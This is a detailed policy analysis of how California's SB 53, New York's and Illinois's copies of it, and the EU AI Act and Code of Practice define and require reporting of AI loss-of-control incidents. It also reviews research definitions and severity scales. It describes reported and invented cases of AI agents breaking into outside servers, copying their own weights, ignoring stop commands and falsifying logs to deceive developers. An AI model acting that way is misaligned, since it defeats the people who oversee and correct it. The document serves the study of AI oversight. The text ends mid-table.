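On September 29, 2025, California Governor Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower law than SB 1047, which he had vetoed a year earlier. New York rewrote its RAISE Act to use California's definitions in March 2026, and Illinois adopted the same definitions that July. Under all three laws, a developer that loses control of a model has to report the incident as a loss of control only if it causes death or injury.

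### Catastrophic risk as a chain of conditions

SB 53 uses "catastrophic risk" mainly to set out what developers must plan for. In the codified text on Counsel Stack, a legal research site, a risk is catastrophic only if it meets every one of these conditions:

1. the risk is foreseeable and material; and
2. a developer's work on a frontier model, or its storage, use or release of one, would materially contribute to the harm; and
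3. the harm would be death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss; and
4. the harm would arise from a single incident; and
5. in that incident, the model would be
   - giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or
   - acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, or
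   - "evading the control of its frontier developer or user"; and
6. no exclusion applies.

The exclusions cover information already available from another source, lawful federal government activity, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

To count as catastrophic, a risk must meet both a size test (50 people or $1 billion) and an event test (weapon, crime or evasion), so evading control is not enough by itself. If a model was certain to escape but could foreseeably injure only ten people and do $10 million of damage, the risk would not qualify. The two figures also can't be combined, so a foreseeable accident with 40 serious injuries and $900 million in damage would not qualify either. The definition sets no minimum probability, except that the risk must be "material".

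The words "arising from a single incident" come straight after the property figure, so a lawyer could argue that they, and the list of weapons, crimes and evasion that depends on them, limit only property damage. On that reading, any foreseeable risk to more than 50 people would be catastrophic, even if it came from a chatbot's bad medical advice. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators dated September 11, applies the phrase to both kinds of harm. A court would probably do the same, because it would be strange to list murder and nuclear weapons only as ways of damaging property.

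### Four kinds of critical safety incident

The duty to report depends on the other term, "critical safety incident", which covers four kinds of event. Any one is enough:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or removal, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm that results when a catastrophic risk materializes;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
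- deception of the developer by a frontier model, under several further conditions.

SB 53 defines neither "loss of control" nor "evading the control". Courts usually presume that legislators who change their wording mean something different, and the two phrases can cover different events. For example, if a software fault locks engineers out of the shutdown system, they have lost control of the model even though it has not evaded their control.

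The loss-of-control clause also has a stricter causal test than the definition of catastrophic risk, because a loss of control has to cause the injury, while a model only has to "materially contribute" to a catastrophe. Suppose an escaped agent slows a hospital's network, and a patient dies after a test result arrives late. The developer could accept that the escape contributed to the death but deny that it was the cause. The injury can be minor, though, because the clause requires only "bodily injury", while the definition of catastrophic risk counts injuries only if they are serious.

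The clause on catastrophic harm has two possible meanings. It could require that more than 50 people were actually hurt or more than $1 billion was lost. Or it could cover any harm from an event that had threatened a catastrophe, such as the release of a biological weapon that killed three people but might have killed thousands. The first reading fits the word "materialization" better, but the second would make the clause much more useful as a warning.

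Deception is the only kind of incident that requires no harm. The model must use deceptive techniques against its developer, so misleading a customer doesn't count, and it must do so to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. Deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" is exempt. This exception covers a test of whether a model will deceive its monitors but not a test of its programming ability, so deception during a programming test could be reportable. The deception must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". As in New York's 2025 bill, there is no baseline for the increase, although the word "materially" excludes small ones.

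The injury requirement weakens SB 53's emergency rule. A developer normally has 15 days to report a critical safety incident. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the reporting section, also on Counsel Stack, gives the developer only 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. But when an escaped agent is about to hurt someone for the first time, there is usually no critical safety incident yet, so the rule creates no duty to warn. The Assembly committee's example of an emergency was a developer detecting that its model had helped develop a bioweapon, but if nobody has used the weapon, that does not clearly fit any of the four kinds of incident.

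### What "evading control" adds

Even if the figure of 50 people applies anyway, one reason for the definition to mention evading control is that the items on weapons and crimes would miss some disasters. Suppose an agent runs the cooling system of a chemical plant. The operators see a fault and order it to stop, but it blocks their commands and carries on, and the gas that escapes kills 60 people. The agent did not help anyone make a weapon. It is hard to call the deaths murder without proof of something like intent, and the operators were supervising the agent the whole time. The definition would still cover the disaster because the agent evaded its user's control.

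If the agent had obeyed every command but made a bad calculation, none of the three items would apply, and the same 60 deaths would fall outside the definition. The item on evasion therefore separates uncontrolled systems from faulty ones. This makes the lack of a definition for "evading" more serious, because after a disaster the developer would have a strong reason to call its model's behavior a mistake.

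The item on evasion also affects duties that apply before any accident. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model they use internally gets around their oversight. They must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use for the state's Office of Emergency Services, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. Without the item, a developer could leave escapes out of these documents unless it expected the escaped model to help with a weapon or commit one of the listed crimes.

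These summaries are one way the state might learn of an escape that hurt nobody. But they cover the developer's risk assessments and need not describe particular incidents. The state also might not receive one until months after the escape.

Evasion adds very little to the definition of an incident. If a model evades control and more than 50 people die or suffer serious injuries, the loss-of-control clause almost certainly applies already, because it requires only one injury. Evasion makes a clear difference only when the damage exceeds $1 billion and nobody is hurt.

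The two definitions affect whistleblowers differently and are easy to confuse. According to the committee's analysis, the law protects employees who reasonably believe that a catastrophic risk has created a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety. Such a danger can exist before anyone is hurt. The San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* instead treats the four kinds of incident as the dangers that employees may report with legal protection, and concludes that harm must usually come first. The incident definition actually limits who is protected, because the law covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The newspaper's criticism that this leaves out most workers is therefore sound.

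### From the July draft to the September law

SB 53 was broader in the summer of 2025. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection published the July text with the amendments that the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, had accepted. LegiScan's bill record, *CA SB53*, lists further amendments on September 2 and 5.

| Kind of incident | Draft with the July amendments | Law as enacted |
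|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Any unauthorized access, modification or removal | Only if it results in death or bodily injury |
| Catastrophic harm | Harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes | Same words, with a narrower definition of the risk |
| Loss of control | If it causes death, bodily injury, or any damage to or loss of property | Only if it causes death or bodily injury |
| Deception of the developer | Any, outside a test designed to elicit it | Must also demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk |
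| New capability | A model reaches one of the developer's own danger thresholds for the first time | Removed |

According to the committee's summary, the late amendments limited some incidents to those that result in harm. That is accurate for incidents involving model weights, but the loss-of-control clause already required harm in July. The September version removed property damage from the clause, leaving only physical harm to people.

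The July amendments had lowered the casualty figure in the definition of catastrophic risk from 100 people to 50. The July text covered harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", but the final law kept only "single incident". If an escaped model stole $10 million from each of 150 banks over several months, the scheme would total $1.5 billion, but a developer could call it 150 incidents, each far below the threshold.

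Four invented cases show how the enacted definition works:

| Case | Model weights | Catastrophic harm | Loss of control | Deception | Must the developer report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thief copies a model's weights, and police recover the only copy before anyone runs it | No, because nobody is hurt | No | No | No | No |
| A warehouse robot run by a frontier model ignores a stop command and bruises a worker | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
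| An agent defies its operators and destroys a payment company's records, costing $900 million but hurting nobody | No | Probably not, because the loss is below $1 billion | No, because nobody is hurt | No | Probably not |
| During a programming test, a model falsifies its logs to hide from its developer that it has given itself extra permissions | No | No | No | Yes, if this demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Depends on the risk |

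The July draft would have required the developer to report all four, but the enacted law requires it to report the bruise and probably not the $900 million loss.

Legislators had a good reason to change the property clause. The July draft set no minimum for property damage and included intangible property, so a coding agent that disobeyed an instruction and deleted one valuable file might have qualified. Frontier models do far too much work for that to be a useful trigger. But instead of removing property damage altogether, legislators could have set a minimum of, say, $1 million, much as the chemical industry sets minimum quantities for leaks.

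The change to the clause on model weights is harder to defend. "Unauthorized access" alone may have been too broad, because it could cover an employee who opened the wrong folder. But the theft of a complete set of weights is rare and clear, and the state would want to know about it immediately. If the thief later uses the copy to hurt someone, the developer may never find out that its model was involved.

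Other parts of SB 53 reduce the need for such a narrow definition by making a broad reporting duty easier for companies to accept. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the September amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

### Who asked for the harm requirement

The committee said the September amendments were meant "to address opposition concerns" but did not say who wanted each change. At the July hearing, Wiener had given "a loss of model control" as an example of what developers would report, according to a transcript published by CalMatters, a California news organization. At the September hearing, he credited intensive work with "stakeholders including the administration" (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2025). Adam Billen of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, also described negotiations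 with Newsom's administration. Encode separately told CalMatters that the governor's office had helped shape the final amendments (*Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*).

The San Francisco Public Press tried to learn more about the late amendments, but its reporting does not establish who asked for the injury requirements. Wiener could not recall the details of the amendments, and a spokesperson declined to name the people and organizations involved. The Senate Rules Committee released letters sent to other committees but no direct communications with Wiener or his staff. Wiener's office acknowledged discussions with the trade group TechNet and said that Anthropic had provided "technical assistance". Sunny Gandhi of Encode described pressure from AI companies, but it concerned whistleblower protections.

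The Chamber of Progress, which had also opposed New York's bill, came closest to arguing publicly for the harm requirements. In a letter quoted in the committee's July analysis, the group called evasion of human control a highly abstract risk and asked for clear technical criteria. It worried that companies might face investigation over what a model might enable "rather than what it has demonstrably done".

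That is a reasonable objection to penalties based on forecasts, but it does not justify the September changes to the incident list. The theft of model weights can be shown to have happened, whether or not it leads to an injury. The amendments also added a forecast to the deception clause by requiring developers to judge whether catastrophic risk has increased. They did not add the technical criteria for "evading the control" that the Chamber of Progress had asked for.

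California's main business groups were still asking for changes after the September amendments. In the extracts from their joint letter that the committee's analysis includes, they discuss the size of the developers covered, trade secrets, whistleblowers, deadlines and penalties, but not the requirement that a loss of control injure someone. They argued that a developer might not know all the facts within 15 days, but SB 53 already allows it to file an amended report later.

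### New York and Illinois copy the definitions

The San Francisco Public Press, citing City & State New York, reports that New York Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the whole RAISE Act with language taken almost word for word from California's SB 53. OpenAI and a political action committee funded by technology investors had lobbied her to align the two laws. The Public Press reports that the bill's sponsors resisted and preserved its stronger accountability provisions. But the amended text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists the same four kinds of critical safety incident as SB 53, in the same words. It keeps the sponsors' 72-hour deadline but not their original list of incidents, which included behavior no user requested.

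The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) uses the same two definitions. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes an emerging common state model. The three laws differ more in what happens after an incident than in their definitions. Hoodline's *Illinois Puts Big AI on the Hot Seat* (2026) describes Illinois's penalties, which only the state's attorney general can seek.

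| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Normal deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred, or learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it did | 72 hours after learning facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred |
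| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Recipient of the normal report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
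| First annual summary of incidents | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |

The shorter deadline helps less than it seems because it usually starts only after someone is hurt. Suppose an agent escapes on March 1 and first injures someone on June 1, and the developer learns of each event the day it happens. The developer would have until June 16 to report in California and until June 4 in New York or Illinois. If the escape itself counted as an incident, as it might have under New York's 2025 bill, a 72-hour deadline would fall on March 4.

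California and New York require all frontier developers to report incidents, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million can be fined for failing to report.

Illinois also requires large developers to hire independent auditors every year from 2028. The auditors will check compliance with the section on safety frameworks and transparency, not the duty to report incidents, which is in a separate section. They may examine how a company looks for incidents, because its framework has to cover that. But a company could pass the audit without reporting an escape that hurt nobody, because the law does not require it to.

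Some law firms' summaries make the Illinois law look broader than it is. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* keeps the injury requirement for loss of control but omits it for unauthorized access to weights. MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* omits it for both. It also lists "any incident signaling a materially increased catastrophic risk", although the statute covers such incidents only if a model deceived its developer. A company that followed these summaries would send some unnecessary reports, which would do little damage. More seriously, legislators elsewhere might believe these states will receive a report of every stolen model and every escape.

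The states could still correct the definitions. New York's and Illinois's annual reports must include any recommended updates to their laws. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year to the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers covered, but this duty does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident. In November 2025 Wiener told reporters he had no plans to update SB 53.

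## Loss of control in the European Union's AI rules, 2024 to 2026

The EU requires developers of the most capable models to plan for loss of control, regardless of how many people it might hurt. These developers must report an incident only if it is "serious", which the AI Act defines by the harm it leads to. The planning duty clearly covers a model escaping without hurting anyone, but it is doubtful whether the reporting duty does.

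### Systemic risk and serious incidents

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models began a year later. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the figure in the American state laws. Developers of such models must assess and reduce the systemic risks, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

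The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the Act's definitions, gives three conditions for a systemic risk:

1. It is specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that at least match those of the most advanced general-purpose models.
2. It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because they cause, or could foreseeably cause, harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
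3. It can spread "at scale across the value chain", which includes the companies and products that build on a model.

None of these conditions contains a number, so no fixed figure decides whether the duty applies. The size of a harm still matters, and the developer has to estimate it, because the Act defines risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be.

A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of these harms:

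- a death, or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

This is a harm trigger, but it covers more kinds of harm than California's, which requires death or bodily injury for loss of control. Two of the invented cases used earlier for California would have the opposite result in Europe. The agent that destroyed a payment company's records at a cost of $900 million would almost certainly have caused a serious incident. The warehouse robot that bruised a worker would not have, because a bruise is not serious harm.

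Neither definition mentions loss of control. That term comes from a code of practice.

### The Code's definition

The Act leaves much of the detail to a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025. Companies can use its Safety and Security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) to show that they comply with the Act, but following the chapter is not conclusive proof.

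Companies that sign the *Safety & Security Chapter* must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The Future of Life Institute's copy of the chapter defines loss of control as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It then lists possible causes, including deception, self-replication, resistance to goal changes, and a model building other AI systems by itself.

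The entry on cyberattacks covers only large-scale ones, but the entry on loss of control gives no casualty or damage figure and does not mention size in any other way. A company that is unsure whether something counts must read the list in light of the Act's definition of systemic risk. That definition gives the company a good reason to exclude a case in which a chatbot gets round a guardrail once, because that failure alone is unlikely to have a significant effect on the EU market.

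The Code's definition refers to "humans", not the developer, losing control, so a stolen model that obeys the thief does not seem to fit it. The Code deals with theft mainly through separate security commitments, which cover both attacks by people and attempts by a model to copy itself out.

The definition is vague in places. For example, it does not specify how often a shutdown command must work before the company can "reliably" shut a model down. The vagueness matters less than it would in a reporting law, where someone would have to decide within a few days whether a particular escape met the definition. Here, the company uses the definition to decide what to test and prepare for.

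### How a company decides that the risk is acceptable

A company that has signed the Code first writes scenarios in which people lose control of its model, then tests the model's abilities and tendencies, and then estimates the probability and severity of the harm. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate". One of the Code's examples pairs a percentage range with a range of damage in euros, so a company may use a damage figure if it finds one helpful.

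The company then compares the results with its own risk tiers, which are compulsory for loss of control. The tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, though the company can add other measures, and at least one must be a tier the model has not reached. The company must also describe the safeguards it would need at each tier. OpenAI, which signed the Code, does not link particular safeguards to individual loss-of-control tiers. This seems to fall short of the requirement, although the Code requires only a high-level description.

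The comparison must include a safety margin for errors in the tests and for safeguards that might fail. Suppose a company decides that a model reaches a tier if it gets past the company's monitors in 10% of simulated attempts, and its model succeeds in 7%. If the company thinks its tests could be missing a third of what the model can do, the true rate might be 10.5%, so it should treat the model as having reached the tier.

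The company may continue developing, selling or using the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and if necessary restrict or withdraw the model. Before release, it sends the AI Office a report that justifies its decision and describes the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

In effect, this process lets each company set its own capability threshold. Its weakness is that the Code doesn't specify how much risk is too much, so two companies could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. The AI Office would then have to show that one of them had justified its tiers badly.

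### Who signed and who refused

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It called the copyright provisions an overreach and said other parts of the rules would harm innovation.

Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

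Kaplan was criticizing the Code as a whole. His point that it goes beyond the Act has some merit for one clause on reporting, the one that matters most for an escape that causes no harm.

### Whether a company must report an escape that hurts nobody

The Act requires reports "without undue delay". The Code turns this into four deadlines for a first report, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved. A company must report even if it only has reasonable grounds to suspect that its model caused the incident.

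| Result of the model's involvement | Deadline | Is this result in the Act's definition of a serious incident? |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Yes |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or a model copying out its own weights | 5 days | No |
| A death | 10 days | Yes |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | Yes |

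If a serious breach is enough by itself under the clause in the second row, signatories have promised to report some escapes that harm nobody. The wording supports this reading, because the clause names the copying of weights without mentioning any further harm. The Code also requires companies to interpret it in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk.

The other interpretation is that the clause only shortens the reporting deadline for breaches that also cause a harm on the Act's list. For example, a report on a cyberattack that seriously damaged property would be due in five days instead of 15. The Code's glossary supports this reading, because under it the Act's definition of a term prevails where there is one, and the Act defines "serious incident".

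The second interpretation is probably legally stronger, since a voluntary code cannot widen a duty in the Act. But a company that signed the Code and did not report a model copying its own weights would have trouble justifying its silence, because the five-day deadline appears to cover such events.

| Invented case | Harm on the Act's list? | First report to the AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| An agent leaves its sandbox but reaches only ordinary files on the developer's own computers | No | Not required |
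| A model copies its weights to a rented server, and engineers delete the copy an hour later | Probably not | Within 5 days, if a breach is enough by itself |
| An agent spends a day on another company's server and copies commercial files | Only if this is serious harm to property | Within 5 days, if a breach is enough or the harm qualifies |
| The same agent copies patients' medical records | Arguably, because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU | Within 5 days, if either argument succeeds |

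The Commission's guidance has not settled which incidents companies must report for general-purpose models. In September 2025 the European Commission (2025) published draft guidance on serious incidents, but it covered a separate duty for "high-risk" AI systems and expressly excluded the duty for general-purpose models. Two months later the Commission issued a form for reporting incidents with those models. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* describes it as a set of fields based on the information that the Code requires. The form helps a company that has already decided to report, but does little to help it decide whether to. The law firm Latham & Watkins observed that the Code itself leaves the criteria for reporting open.

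Near misses have a smaller role. Companies must consider them when they identify risks. If a near miss suggests that a model's risks are no longer acceptable, the company must reassess its whole safety framework. If it updates the framework, it must send the new version to the AI Office within five business days of approving it, with an explanation of the changes. The AI Office might learn about a harmless escape this way, but only if the company decides that its framework needs changing.

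The Code encourages companies to report incidents by not treating a report as an admission of wrongdoing. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* compares this to the EU's rules on data breaches, under which a notification does not automatically lead to a penalty, but leaves open whether the principle will hold in practice. The first companies to report a serious escape will therefore be taking some risk.

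### Enforcement after the incidents of 2026

The AI Office could not enforce the rules for general-purpose models until August 2, 2026. Since then, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their market access and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

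By then, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Reuters reported on July 31 that the Commission was already talking to OpenAI and Anthropic.

The companies' reports that summer show that the duty to report serious incidents was unclear. According to Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, OpenAI filed a report that the Act may not have required. In September a Commission spokesperson said OpenAI had not formally reported a security incident known as "RubyGems", although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, which published the spokesperson's statement, noted that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report.

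The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties. On October 9, the European Commission convened a special meeting of its scientific panel to discuss, among other things, "incidents of loss of control of models".

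Five days later Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used, but she did not name the companies. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relayed a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests because the AI Office found that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

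These questions are mostly about planning, which is sensible because the AI Office can ask whether a company's containment was adequate without first proving that an escape caused a listed harm.

Lawyers have raised a different objection, which could mean that neither duty applies. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". An unreleased model that escapes during a test seems to fit this exclusion closely. The Code defines "model" by reference to the Act, so the exclusion may limit the Code too.

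There are good arguments that an unreleased model's escape is reportable. Under the Code, companies should manage risk throughout a model's life, including development before release. Future of Life Institute's *Recital 110*, a copy of part of the Act's preamble, also states that systemic risks can arise at any point in the lifecycle. However, a preamble cannot override a definition, so these passages may not be enough to require a report.

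Under the planning duty, a company assessing a model already on the market must take account of incidents and near misses involving similar models. So if an unreleased model breaks out of a sandbox, the AI Office can still ask what the escape reveals about the company's released models and the safeguards they share. The exclusion for unreleased models does not apply if the model was already on the market when it escaped.

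The Commission had not opened formal proceedings by early December. Faisal (2026), in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*, relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing cases against OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them in December or January. Under procedural rules in force since August 10, the companies could respond in writing to the Commission's preliminary findings.

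## Whether loss of control can have a magnitude

California sets a casualty or dollar figure for the losses of control that developers must plan for, while the European code sets none. Researchers also disagree about whether to define loss of control by what people can no longer do, how hard it would be to recover, or how much damage would follow.

### Definitions without a casualty count

In the latest International AI Safety Report, control is lost only if nobody has it and regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible. Bengio and colleagues thus set a threshold for the difficulty of recovery but not for the number of deaths. They expect such scenarios to vary in severity, with human extinction as the worst. The 2025 edition required "no clear path to regaining control", which left it uncertain whether control would count as lost if there were a clear but extremely costly path. *The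 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still uses the older wording, and covers people passively handing control to AI as well as systems that actively undermine it.

Other definitions don't require recovery to be difficult. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, describes a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The UN General Assembly established the panel of 40 experts, and Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the Safety Report, co-chairs it. The panel may have used looser wording because it was discussing the Hugging Face break-in. People stopped the break-in, so the stricter definition would probably exclude it.

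*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) treats control as lost when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behavior. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) treats it as lost when the operator cannot prevent, constrain or reverse undesired outcomes. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research institute RAND, requires a failure of human oversight with "potentially catastrophic consequences", so harm must be possible but need not occur.

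These differences affect the invented case of the agent that spent a day on another company's server before an engineer stopped it.

| Definition | Who loses control | Must recovery be difficult? | Is harm part of the definition? | Does the one-day escape count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | Everyone | Yes, extremely costly or impossible | No | No, because one command ended it |
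| *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* | Humans | Yes, with no clear path | No | No |
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Humans | No | No | Probably, for the day when nobody knew |
| Uuk and colleagues | The developer | No | No | Probably |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | The operator | Yes, the operator cannot prevent, constrain or reverse the outcomes | Outcomes must be undesired | Arguable, because nobody can undo the copying of the files |
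| Somani and colleagues | The people overseeing the system | No | Consequences must be potentially catastrophic | Depends on what the agent could have done next |

Part of the disagreement is about whose control matters. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), Chin, Chiodo and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this view, control is always relative to a person or group and to a level, so a company can lose control of one agent for an afternoon and keep control of its network. They also distinguish losing control of an AI system from losing control of the things people care about, such as a reliable food supply. Other writers often assume, without explaining how, that the first loss leads to the second.

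### A scale measured in dollars

The best-developed scale comes from Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization. It grades cases by severity, meaning how many people an event affects and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to stop the system and the harmful process it has started. A "Deviation" does limited harm and is easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and does the most severe harm possible, such as human extinction.

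To see what other researchers meant by the term, they reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fit at least one of four published definitions. Only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. Eight of these were Bounded, four were Strict and none was a Deviation. They concluded that Deviations should not count as loss of control. That excludes the coding agent that deleted Jason Lemkin's database and OpenAI's Operator agent, which bought something without the user's consent after being told only to find the cheapest option.

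Stix and colleagues set the boundary between Deviation and Bounded at about $1.4 billion. They took the figure from a 2011 US government risk assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it caused at least $1 billion in losses, and adjusted it for inflation. The assessment used a threshold of only $100 million for earthquakes, floods and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure, but they chose the highest figure. An AI agent that destroyed records worth $900 million would therefore fall below the boundary, although the assessment would have treated a flood that did the same damage as a national-level event.

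The 12 scenarios don't support that figure either. The smallest would cost about $30 billion, so a boundary of $5 billion or $20 billion would have fitted them equally well. None was small, which is unsurprising because people who write about the dangers of future AI mostly describe disasters.

A more serious problem is that the researchers used the same estimate of economic damage for both severity and persistence, which can differ greatly. A model that copied itself to an unknown server and then did nothing would be very persistent but not yet severe, and a single dollar figure cannot express that. The researchers acknowledge that their boundaries are inexact and that economic damage may not be the best measure.

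The categories are still useful for deciding which disasters a government should prepare for. They would work badly as a trigger for reporting because, as Stix and colleagues suggest, some Deviations may be "canaries in the coal mine" for much larger losses of control.

### The case against a casualty threshold

A casualty threshold for loss of control could be a category mistake, which means attributing to something a property that things of its kind cannot have. Control is a relation between people and a system, while deaths are one possible result of losing it. People in older fields often use "loss of control" without reference to harm. According to Stix and colleagues, it can mean in aviation that an aircraft has left its intended flight path, and in road safety that a car's rotation has taken it off the driver's intended course. A driver whose car spins on an icy road has lost control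 even if the car hits nothing.

The amount of harm also depends on where the system is. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) observed that the Hugging Face break-in had limited immediate consequences, but that similar behavior in a hospital or power grid could have been much worse. The agent and the developer's mistake could be the same in each case. Bengio and colleagues write that severity is affected by how critical the connected systems are, what the AI can reach and what people have authorized it to do.

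The most practical argument against a harm trigger is that it may apply too late. A model that has copied itself to computers its developer cannot find may be impossible to recover by the time it hurts anyone. Uuk and colleagues warn that people may be unable to detect the most severe incidents, attribute them to an AI system or recover from them. Stix and colleagues call loss of control a "creeping problem" because it may be hard to identify when control was lost and the damage may come later.

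Uuk and colleagues also object to requiring the same standard of evidence for every risk. A risk with a complicated chain of causes can look less well established than one with a simple chain, even if the two are equally dangerous. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* similarly recommends that legislators rely on modeling, simulation and historical comparison as well as observed harms.

These are strong reasons not to wait for deaths, but they are weaker against a threshold based on a forecast. A law about "losses of control that could kill more than 50 people" selects events by what they could lead to, as California's planning rule does, without confusing the event with its result. The objection to such a law is the practical difficulty of making the forecast.

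### The case for some measure

Without any measure of magnitude, very many malfunctions would qualify as loss of control. Read literally, the European phrase about losing the ability to "reliably direct" a model covers a model that cheats on a test. The Hawley–Blumenthal definition includes any AI system that behaves contrary to its instructions or programming, a description that fits many ordinary software faults. An AI policy specialist interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* called loss of control "poorly defined" and thought it covered a very wide spectrum. Chin and colleagues accept that, on their definition, the potential for loss of control has existed for a long time. That is reasonable for a general theory of control, but a statute that broad would be useless.

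Stix and colleagues worry that if officials repeatedly hear "loss of control" used for trivial faults, they may come to see the whole risk as remote and speculative, and ignore a serious warning.

Severe legal powers also need a proportionate justification. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* divides responses into three classes of increasing severity. The mildest class of responses to an AI system that intentionally undermines human control includes closer monitoring and isolating particular systems. The middle class includes shutting down networks and denying the AI computing power. In the most severe class, governments would shut down power and production, accepting catastrophic side effects to prevent an existential disaster. A long power cut could kill people who depend on medical equipment, so no government should order one merely because an agent has left its sandbox.

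*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), which discusses Chinese policy, also defines "AI catastrophe" by magnitude, as deaths, injuries or property losses on the scale of a major natural disaster or worse. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics.

Proportionality is a good reason to put a magnitude of harm in the rule that grants an emergency power, but that doesn't mean the magnitude belongs in the definition of loss of control. A law could define the event broadly, require a short report of it, and let officials shut down a data center only if they also expected very great harm.

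### Measuring the loss itself

The magnitude of an event can be measured without counting victims. Seismologists can rate an earthquake by the energy it releases, even if it hurts nobody, and the chemical industry grades leaks by the amount released. For AI, possible measures include how long the loss of control lasted, how many copies or agents were involved, what they gained access to, and what it took to regain control.

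| Invented case | Duration | Copies nobody can stop | Access gained | Cost of regaining control | People hurt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
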